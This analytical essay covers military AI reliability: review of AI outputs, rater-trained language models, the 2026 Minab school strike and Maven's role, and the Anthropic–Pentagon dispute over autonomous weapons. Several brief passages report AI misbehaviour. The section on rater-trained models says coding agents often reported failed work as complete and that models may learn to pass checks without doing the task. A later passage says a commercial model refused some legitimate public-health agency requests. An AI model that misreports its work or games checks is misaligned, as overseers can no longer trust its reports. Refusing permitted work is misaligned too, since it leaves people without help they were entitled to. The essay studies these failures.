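The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone because doctors and models made different mistakes. The researchers combined separate diagnoses by a fixed procedure, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. That may explain why their result was so much better than the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection.

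In 2025, DASH-2, one of a series of US Air Force experiments comparing people and AI on military planning, had AI tools and human teams propose ways to attack targets. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an AI tool could produce a plan in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But some of the AI plans ignored important facts, such as weather unsuitable for the infrared-guided weapons they chose. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reports that the software was about as accurate as the people, and that one change would have raised the share of valid plans from 70 to over 90 percent.

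DASH-3 followed that autumn, with tools from six companies and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the human planners' plans. The human planners took about 19 minutes per plan.

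The comparison favors the machine in several ways. The 97 percent figure is for the best of six tools. Its developers reformatted the briefing documents so the software could read them, while the people had to absorb about 20 pages and often forgot parts under pressure. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and one participant had only two years' training. Viability was also the evaluators' opinion, since nobody carried out the plans. Still, planners in real wars also get tired and face unfamiliar problems, so the people's difficulties are relevant to real use. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operations.

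When software produces plans quickly, people's work shifts from planning to checking. A tool that generates a plan every 10 seconds makes 360 in an hour, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need 12 hours to check them. This time pressure already exists. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, American software gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The published DASH results don't show how well people would check plans. People whose own plans were viable only 48 percent of the time might still recognize a good one, much as weaker chess players can follow a grandmaster's move once someone explains it.

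### Making review work better

Airport security software tests screeners during ordinary work by projecting the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag, then showing them whether they found it. The air force could similarly mix deliberately wrong labels into an officer's queue. This would measure the officer's catch rate, which nobody can otherwise know. Estimating a rate of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 planted errors.

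Planted errors also make errors less rare, since adding 50 to the 1,000 buildings would raise the share of wrong labels from 2 to 6.7 percent. In laboratory searches, inserting known targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kinds of target inserted. Practice on labels that are wrong because of smoke may therefore do little to help people spot labels that are wrong because a building's use has changed. The software must also reveal each planted error at once, before anyone acts on it. Wolfe and colleagues did this with their test scans so that no radiologist would try to contact the doctor of a patient who didn't exist.

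Another remedy is to have the officer judge the building before seeing the model's label, which could otherwise anchor the officer's judgement. Anchoring means that people's estimates shift towards a number or answer they have already seen. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, people asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 would estimate its price about $35,000 higher than people asked the same question with $30,000.

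Suppose the officer, working alone, is right about 95 percent of buildings and the model about 98 percent. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 68 of the 1,000 buildings and agree on a wrong label for only 1. Analysts can then investigate the 68 thoroughly. But if 10 of the model's errors come from a record that also misleads the officer, about 10 wrong labels will go unnoticed.

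The evidence for having the officer judge first is indirect. The medical groups did well by combining separate opinions, but in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people committed to an answer first and then usually kept it. A fixed rule that sends every disagreement to a third person avoids relying on the officer to change their answer. Judging first also takes much more time, because the officer has to do the whole job instead of glancing at a label.

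For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues recommend an approach that takes less human work. The AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, which is a form of abstention. This approach would have been disastrous with the Air Force targeting system described earlier, because that system was overconfident.

None of these methods finds errors that come from a source everyone trusts. To find them, auditors need to check a random sample against independent sources. If they check 100 of the 1,000 buildings, they have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the 10 errors from the bad record. If they trace that error to the record, they can then check every other building that depends on the record.

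Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI failure. The reports and boards would supply feedback that verification alone cannot. But boards that investigate only known failures would miss the rest, so they would also need random audits.

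### How ratings train language models

Human judgement also shapes language models before anyone uses them. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r so that the scores match people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

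Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The scores measure what raters prefer, which may differ from what is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a polished one that contains an error. If they notice the error 40 percent of the time and otherwise choose the polished answer, the wrong answer wins 60 percent of comparisons and its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training will then push the model towards the wrong answer, and will push it towards the correct one only if raters notice the error more than half the time.

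Ratings therefore work well when raters can check the answers, but when they can't, ratings reward answers that look right. More raters would not help, since they would only measure the same preference more precisely. This preference could be one reason the coding agents described earlier so often reported failed work as complete, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

When software can check a result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof, developers can reward the result instead of the impression it makes on people. A model may still learn to pass the check without doing the task. No such check exists for an assessment of what an enemy is doing inside a building.

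Developers also use AI models as raters and reviewers. An AI reviewer can read every output, look up sources and repeat calculations, which no officer has time to do for thousands of buildings. But if developers trained it on the same data or the same people's ratings as the model it reviews, it may approve that model's mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that agents built on one model tend to fail together, which is a reason not to use a model to check itself. A reviewer from another developer is better, and one that draws on a different source, such as radio intercepts, is better still.

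The air force can test whether such a reviewer makes the same errors as the building model before relying on it. It already has 20 peacetime pictures that the model labelled wrongly. If the reviewer errs on 2 percent of pictures in general, and its errors are independent of the model's, it should get none or perhaps one of these 20 wrong. If it gets 12 wrong, it will miss most of the model's errors.

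## When the data are out of date: the strike on the school in Minab

A reviewer cannot correct a model's mistake if both rely on the same wrong record. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

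### What a decision needs from its data

Data used to decide on a strike must be current. A picture shows a building only on the day it was taken, so each record needs the date when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. The date when someone last approved the record is no substitute, because a person can approve it without looking at the building again.

Officers also need to know where the data came from. If three databases list a building as a barracks, two of the entries may be copies of the first, which would leave only one source.

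The data must cover the conditions in which a model will be used. For the hypothetical building model, these include smoke, decoys and civilian buildings next to military ones. The labels must be correct, and someone who finds a wrong one must be able to get it corrected in the database that planners use.

A perfect model does not make up for old data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of sites change their use each year and nobody updates the records. After seven years, about 7 percent of the records (1 − 0.99⁷) are wrong, or some 70 sites on a list of 1,000. A model that reads seven-year-old pictures without error will still mislabel those 70 sites, because the pictures show their former use.

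Newer pictures can therefore reduce errors more than a better model can. The building model mislabels 2 percent of pictures, and with seven-year-old pictures about 8.5 percent of its labels would be wrong today. Halving the model's error rate would reduce that to about 7.7 percent, while halving the age of the pictures would reduce it to about 5.3 percent.

Keeping such a list current is manageable in peacetime. If an analyst needs half an hour per site, checking 1,000 sites once a year takes 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. At any moment, the average record would be six months old, and about 5 of the 1,000 would be wrong.

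### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the IRGC compound next to it. Amnesty International found that it had been separate since at least 2016, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

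At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts its report.

Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what happens to the target after they report one.

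Repeated reviews add little protection if every reviewer reads the same old record.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already there. If both reports are right, the age of the imagery can't fully explain the strike. Either someone misread the pictures or nobody compared them with an even older label.

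The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem predates the Iran war, as some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. If records became outdated at the invented rate of 1 percent a year, 18 percent of 20-year-old records would be wrong.

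Senior commanders approved strikes on Iranian targets despite warnings in important databases about how old some of the intelligence was, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

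If that account is correct, better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the strike. Dating a record helps only if someone must check the site or take it off the list when the date is old.

American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

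Human reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. This check should have given them another chance to notice the error. Reviewers who saw an anomaly could request that software compare satellite images more closely, but those who had only outdated information would have had little reason to suspect one.

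### The strike and the number of dead

The missiles seem to have worked as intended. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided munitions hit the site, not stray weapons whose guidance or propulsion had failed. Amnesty International (2026) concluded from video, satellite images and interviews with three independent sources that there had been an air strike, and noted that the roof had collapsed flat, as it would after a strike from above. Dawn reported that Amnesty identified the likely weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only American forces were using in this war.

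Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175 dead in March. Iranian state media reported the highest total, 168 children and 14 adults.

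Estimates of the number of children killed range from about 120, in the Los Angeles Times report, to 168, in state media. A separate UN communication in July gave 168 as the total number of deaths, so one of these two sources may have misreported the other's figure.

### Maven and the pace of the first day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, drone footage and intelligence reports. Officers use it to find possible targets, rank them, and choose the aircraft and weapons for each strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

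Maven also contained Anthropic's language model Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarized documents, while Maven as a whole suggested targets. The Decoder reports that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

Checking a thousand targets at an assumed 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of work. Finishing in 24 hours would require 21 people working without pause, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. In each half hour, a checker would have to look at a recent picture, search for other evidence and settle any doubt, so difficult sites would take longer.

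Still, 63 is a small number for a military that employs thousands of people to gather intelligence and prepare target lists. Central Command had compiled much of its list over decades, so most of the checking could have been done before the first day. Skill may have been scarcer than staff or time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

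Even fewer people had the job of looking for civilians. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team was cut from ten people to one. At half an hour per site, ten people could assess 1,000 sites in just over six working days, while one person would need more than twelve weeks. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

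The team was part of a wider programme, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. That is plausible for Minab, where the evidence was easy to find, but the programme was new and had never been used in a campaign of this size.

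Nobody can calculate the error rate of the target list from this one case. If the school was the only mistake among 1,000 targets, 99.9 percent of the list was correct, but other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. People learned of this one because so many children died. A strike on an empty warehouse that the IRGC had left years earlier would probably appear in the records as a success.

### What is known about AI's part

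By 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation. The commander of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Information about AI's role therefore comes from anonymous sources, and much of it is second-hand.

In the first detailed account, in March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame, not the software. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that analysts had chosen in advance. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

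In September, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarizes it, Maven took the old IRGC label from military records and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with the old intelligence and images. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

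凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, which helps explain the overconfidence. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying defects in the intelligence.

These officers apparently believed that the software had done a check which, by its maker's account, it was not meant to do. This differs from ordinary automation bias. If people look less carefully at old records because they expect software to flag them, and the software doesn't, the records may go unchecked.

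The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and Maven later passed it on as a recommendation. The September account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command, because its sources took part in the review and Albergotti's article appeared before the investigators had reported. But all these sources chose what to tell reporters. Military officials may prefer to blame software, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

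It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The site was probably already on Central Command's list, so officers using older tools could have chosen it too. But EconoTimes reports that Maven reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. A slower process would have meant fewer targets on the first day, and perhaps more time to look at each one. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is still unclear how much the recommendation influenced that person.

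An official review could answer some of these questions, but it has moved slowly. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that this stage had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that a separate independent investigation had replaced it. According to the official, Central Command had received the findings in April but needed to look further into failures going back years.

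Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran could have used that information to avoid a similar mistake. In July, Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections.

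### Could software have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person.

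The argument is strong for this building because its use was public, its appearance had changed, and nobody had tried to hide it. A public listing also comes from outside the military's databases, so it does not repeat their errors.

An invented example shows how much such a check might help. Of 1,000 sites, 70 have changed their use. Software flags 90 percent of those, along with 10 percent of the 930 that have not changed, giving 63 correct flags and 93 false ones. Although most of the flags are wrong, reviewers who spend half an hour on each flagged site need 78 hours, instead of the 500 it would take to check every site. If they make no mistakes, only the 7 outdated records that the software missed remain.

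But the claim that AI would have identified the school relies on hindsight, because anyone who already knows that a site is a school can quickly find the right listing. Albergotti doesn't cite a fair test, which would run the software on a whole list of sites, including schools with no listing and barracks near schools, and count both the misses and the false alarms.

Commanders also have to act on the flags. According to Cohen's sources, they had already bypassed warnings that the data were old. A specific flag, such as "a school is listed at this address", would be harder to dismiss than a general warning about age, especially if the general warning appeared for many of the targets on the list. But even a specific flag would not help if a commander in a hurry could approve the target without resolving it.

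If a public listing were enough to remove a site from the target list, an opposing army could adapt by registering its headquarters as a school. A listing should therefore lead to further checks rather than decide the matter by itself, and people must have time to do them.

Comparing images can be unreliable because image recognition can fail badly in conditions that differ from its training. One example is the experimental Air Force system that was right only about 25 percent of the time in 2021. That December, Defense One reported that engineers had first given it pictures of single missiles taken at an oblique angle. It then received pictures of several missiles from another sensor, taken from almost directly above.

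Maven has had similar trouble. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. Both reports are old for this field, and current models may do much better. But the Ukrainian figures for 2025 and 2026, which range from under half to about 70 percent for different tasks, suggest that camouflage and combat conditions still cause trouble. Software could still have spotted painted walls and a football pitch in a clear picture, but these results give more reason to doubt that it would notice a clinic that had moved into an office block without changing the outside.

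Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes new functions that reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and stricter checks before strikes. It has published no figures on how many outdated records the new functions find or miss.

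Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. This limit is sensible, since a mistaken flag could otherwise erase a correct record. But an analyst who confirms that a site has become a school must still get the change into MIDB, and the note an analyst wrote in 2019 never reached that database.

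## Is AI reliable enough for decisions about the use of force?

In the Iran war, Maven recommended targets and officers decided whether to attack them. Software used this way is called decision support. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it, according to a Pentagon definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it first appeared in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition.

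### What armed forces require

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. For some weapons, it may be enough for a commander to choose the area, time and type of target before launch.

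Developers must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and must test again after any software change. The weapon must stay within the commander's limits on time and place, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or get instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

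These rules address several problems that ordinary tests miss, including adaptive opponents and software updates. But they don't specify a maximum failure rate or how confident testers must be, so officials could accept 30 trials without a failure or demand 30,000.

In June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, because no reliable public account of a new text had appeared by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules of its own.

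NSPM-11 also requires agencies to test and validate the AI they adopt. They must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum makes research on reliability a priority, gives officials until 3 October to submit standard test methods, and calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

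The Pentagon is also trying to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 AI strategy aims to deploy the newest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) within 30 days of their public release. Many of these models will summarize documents, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons. But a model inside a system such as Maven can influence attacks without being part of a weapon.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to do independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that were to reduce the staff of its operational test office from 94 to about 45, on the grounds that some of the office's work was redundant. The armed services have their own testers, so this does not halve the military's total testing capacity. But the workload is growing. In a hypothetical case where four suppliers each released a new model every three months, there would be 16 models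 to test a year. At 30 days per model, one team would need 480 days to test them all, so the Pentagon would need at least two teams working in parallel.

Britain has similar rules but puts more emphasis on checking systems after they enter service. The defence ministry's 2022 AI principles require people to keep reviewing and testing whether a system performs within acceptable limits, particularly if it learns over time or moves to a new setting. JSP 936, a directive published in November 2024, sets out how military organizations should apply the principles. The ministry also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American wording, much depends on what counts as appropriate. Britain has not set a general failure rate either.

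### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses instead, and the following January Hegseth's strategy required such a clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

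In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). Amodei objected to their use in such weapons now, but supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement gives no failure rates or test results, though Amodei had told the Pentagon in emails that the company's view came from its training and testing of Claude.

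Two days before the statement, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Both argued that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights, but neither claimed that the models were reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

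Under Secretary Emil Michael made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo. He described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Michael also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but a deployed model stays fixed until somebody replaces it. Any supplier's fixed model can still become less accurate as the world changes. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

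The dispute led to two court cases because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

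On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

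Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the cases showed that the two sides fear different failures. Anthropic worries that a weapon might attack when it should not. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

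Refusals have already caused trouble in civilian work, where the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025 and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Testers of a military model should count both kinds of failure, since making a model more cautious may reduce one and increase the other.

### The argument against fully autonomous weapons

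Anthropic argues that armed forces should not yet use frontier AI in fully autonomous weapons, for three reasons. These weapons need very low failure rates, even in unforeseen conditions. Nobody has shown that current frontier systems achieve such rates. And once the weapon is active, no person remains to catch its errors.

The maximum acceptable failure rate depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a drone searches for tanks around a town, using invented numbers for illustration. On each flight it sees 500 civilian vehicles and wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of them, so in 1,000 flights it will attack about 50. If it also finds and attacks one tank in every 20 flights, half of its attacks will be on civilian vehicles. Cutting that share to 1 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in a million, and demonstrating that rate by the zero-failure rule would take 3 million civilian vehicles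 without a wrong attack.

The first premise is therefore strong for weapons that search among civilians, but weaker for weapons used over a minefield or empty sea, where they encounter few civilians they could attack.

The results described earlier on the US Air Force's overconfident targeting system and on AI agents working among hazards support the second premise. But the first result dates from 2021, and the agents were not choosing targets. The evidence shows that no one has shown publicly that the systems are reliable, but it does not establish that they are unreliable. The Pentagon may also hold classified results.

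Even so, people who want to rely on a weapon should have to show that it works, because those at risk from its errors have no say in its use. If AI models are as easy to manipulate as Michael's memo claims, an enemy could try to manipulate them too, whichever company made them.

The premise also covers only frontier models. Many drones use much smaller models that do one job, such as following a vehicle that an operator has selected. These models are easier to test because their job is narrower, and their makers may have good evidence that they work. Anthropic's experience with Claude is little evidence of whether such models are reliable.

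The third premise needs qualifying, because people still decide where and when to use the weapon. A commander who sends it to an area that civilians have left prevents many errors. But the commander cannot catch an error after launch without a working radio link, and enemy jamming of such links is a major reason for making weapons autonomous. If a thousand drones carry the same model, they may also repeat the same error many times before anyone finds out.

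### Is human error the right comparison?

One objection to the argument is that soldiers also kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake, so a machine need not be nearly perfect to be worth using, as long as it makes fewer such mistakes than the people it replaces. Human control does not guarantee safety, since people's failure to correct an old record contributed to the strike in Minab.

Accepting the objection makes the required failure rate much easier to test. If soldiers wrongly opened fire in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with civilians, about 3,000 encounters without an error would be enough to show that a machine was no worse. An army could stage that many, but it would be hard to make them representative of a war that has not happened, against an enemy who will try to make civilians and soldiers hard to tell apart.

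Armies have no equivalent of the crash and mileage records that made it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. They investigate some wrongful shootings, but nobody counts the occasions when a soldier correctly held fire, so the human error rate is largely unknown.

A weapon with a lower error rate can also lead to more deaths if it makes attacks cheaper and more frequent. Suppose soldiers with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 have 10,000 encounters with civilians. They will wrongly fire about 10 times. Machines with half that error rate but 100,000 encounters will wrongly fire about 50 times. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the extra attacks achieve, for example whether they shorten the war.

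So it is right to compare machines with people, but the comparison has to include the number of attacks as well as the error rate. If an army could show that a machine did better on both, in conditions like those of the war the army was fighting, the first premise would be much weaker.

### Narrow defensive tasks

The argument is weakest for defensive weapons. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, since 1980. Few other things look like a missile skimming the sea towards a warship, and engineers can test the gun by firing targets at it and counting how many it stops. The crew may have only seconds to react, so the ship could sink if a person had to approve each shot.

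This objection succeeds against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it gives much less support to using frontier AI, because a gun like Phalanx does not need a general-purpose model. A task that is narrow in one place can also be much harder in another, as it was for the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003.

Small drones pose the same problem today. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for approving the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons. Faster approval makes sense for a remote desert base where anything in the air is probably hostile. At a base near a city, the same weapon would have to recognize police helicopters and hobbyists' drones, and what it shot down could fall on houses. Testers would need separate trials for that setting.

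### Delay and competition

Testing takes time, and people may die for lack of a weapon that would have worked. The corrected Patriot software arrived at Dhahran a day too late. In a hypothetical case, a new defensive system would save 30 lives during the year it takes to test it, but might contain a fault that would kill 200 people in that year. If the chance of such a fault is 10 percent, it is better to use the system at once, because the expected loss is 20 lives, but at 20 percent the expected loss rises to 40 and it is better to wait.

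The break-even point is 15 percent. Commanders can't know whether they are above or below it without some evidence about the system, so the harm from delay is a reason to test quickly rather than skip testing. Armies can also reduce that harm by introducing a weapon in stages. They could first use it with an operator approving each shot, or only where there are no civilians, and record how often it would have been wrong.

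Competition makes waiting harder. NSPM-11 states that America's competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon plans to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

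An army's weapons don't become more reliable because its opponent uses unreliable ones. A drone that attacks friendly troops or falls for decoys may be worse than no drone. But an army that is losing and can't fly remote-controlled drones through jamming may reasonably accept an error rate that it would reject in peacetime. It would still need to know roughly what that rate was. An army at peace has less excuse for not knowing, since it can test its weapons now and decide later how much risk a war would justify.

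### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main objection was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, not to a technology company (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it.

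That concern is reasonable, because a commander can't phone a company for permission while missiles are approaching. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for approval of any exception to the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

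A government can have the final say over weapons and still be wrong about how well they work. The company that trained a model may know more about how it fails than the officers who buy it. But the company also has reasons to exaggerate or play down what it knows, such as its reputation and future sales, so a government should check the company's claims with its own tests. According to the court's order, the Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Outsiders would have learned more about reliability from published results of such tests than from either side's statements.

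The words "any lawful use" permit a use, but they are not evidence that the model can perform well in that use.

### Does human approval make the difference?

Many governments and companies draw the line between software that recommends an attack and a weapon that carries one out by itself. The US military said that people made the final decisions in Iran. But at a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that the software may work faster than people can check its targets.

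How much a reviewer's approval helps depends on what the reviewer can find out in the time available. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong, as in earlier invented examples. Five of the errors are visible in the picture, and the other 15 come from old records that only another source can correct. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can finish in under six hours and catch at most 5 errors. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each and has access to other sources could catch all 20, but would need about 167 hours.

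With quick approval, at least 15 wrong targets remain, compared with 20 with no check. This is a much smaller improvement than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. An autonomous weapon that attacks only ships in a closed area of sea could well be safer than this system, even though nobody approves its individual attacks.

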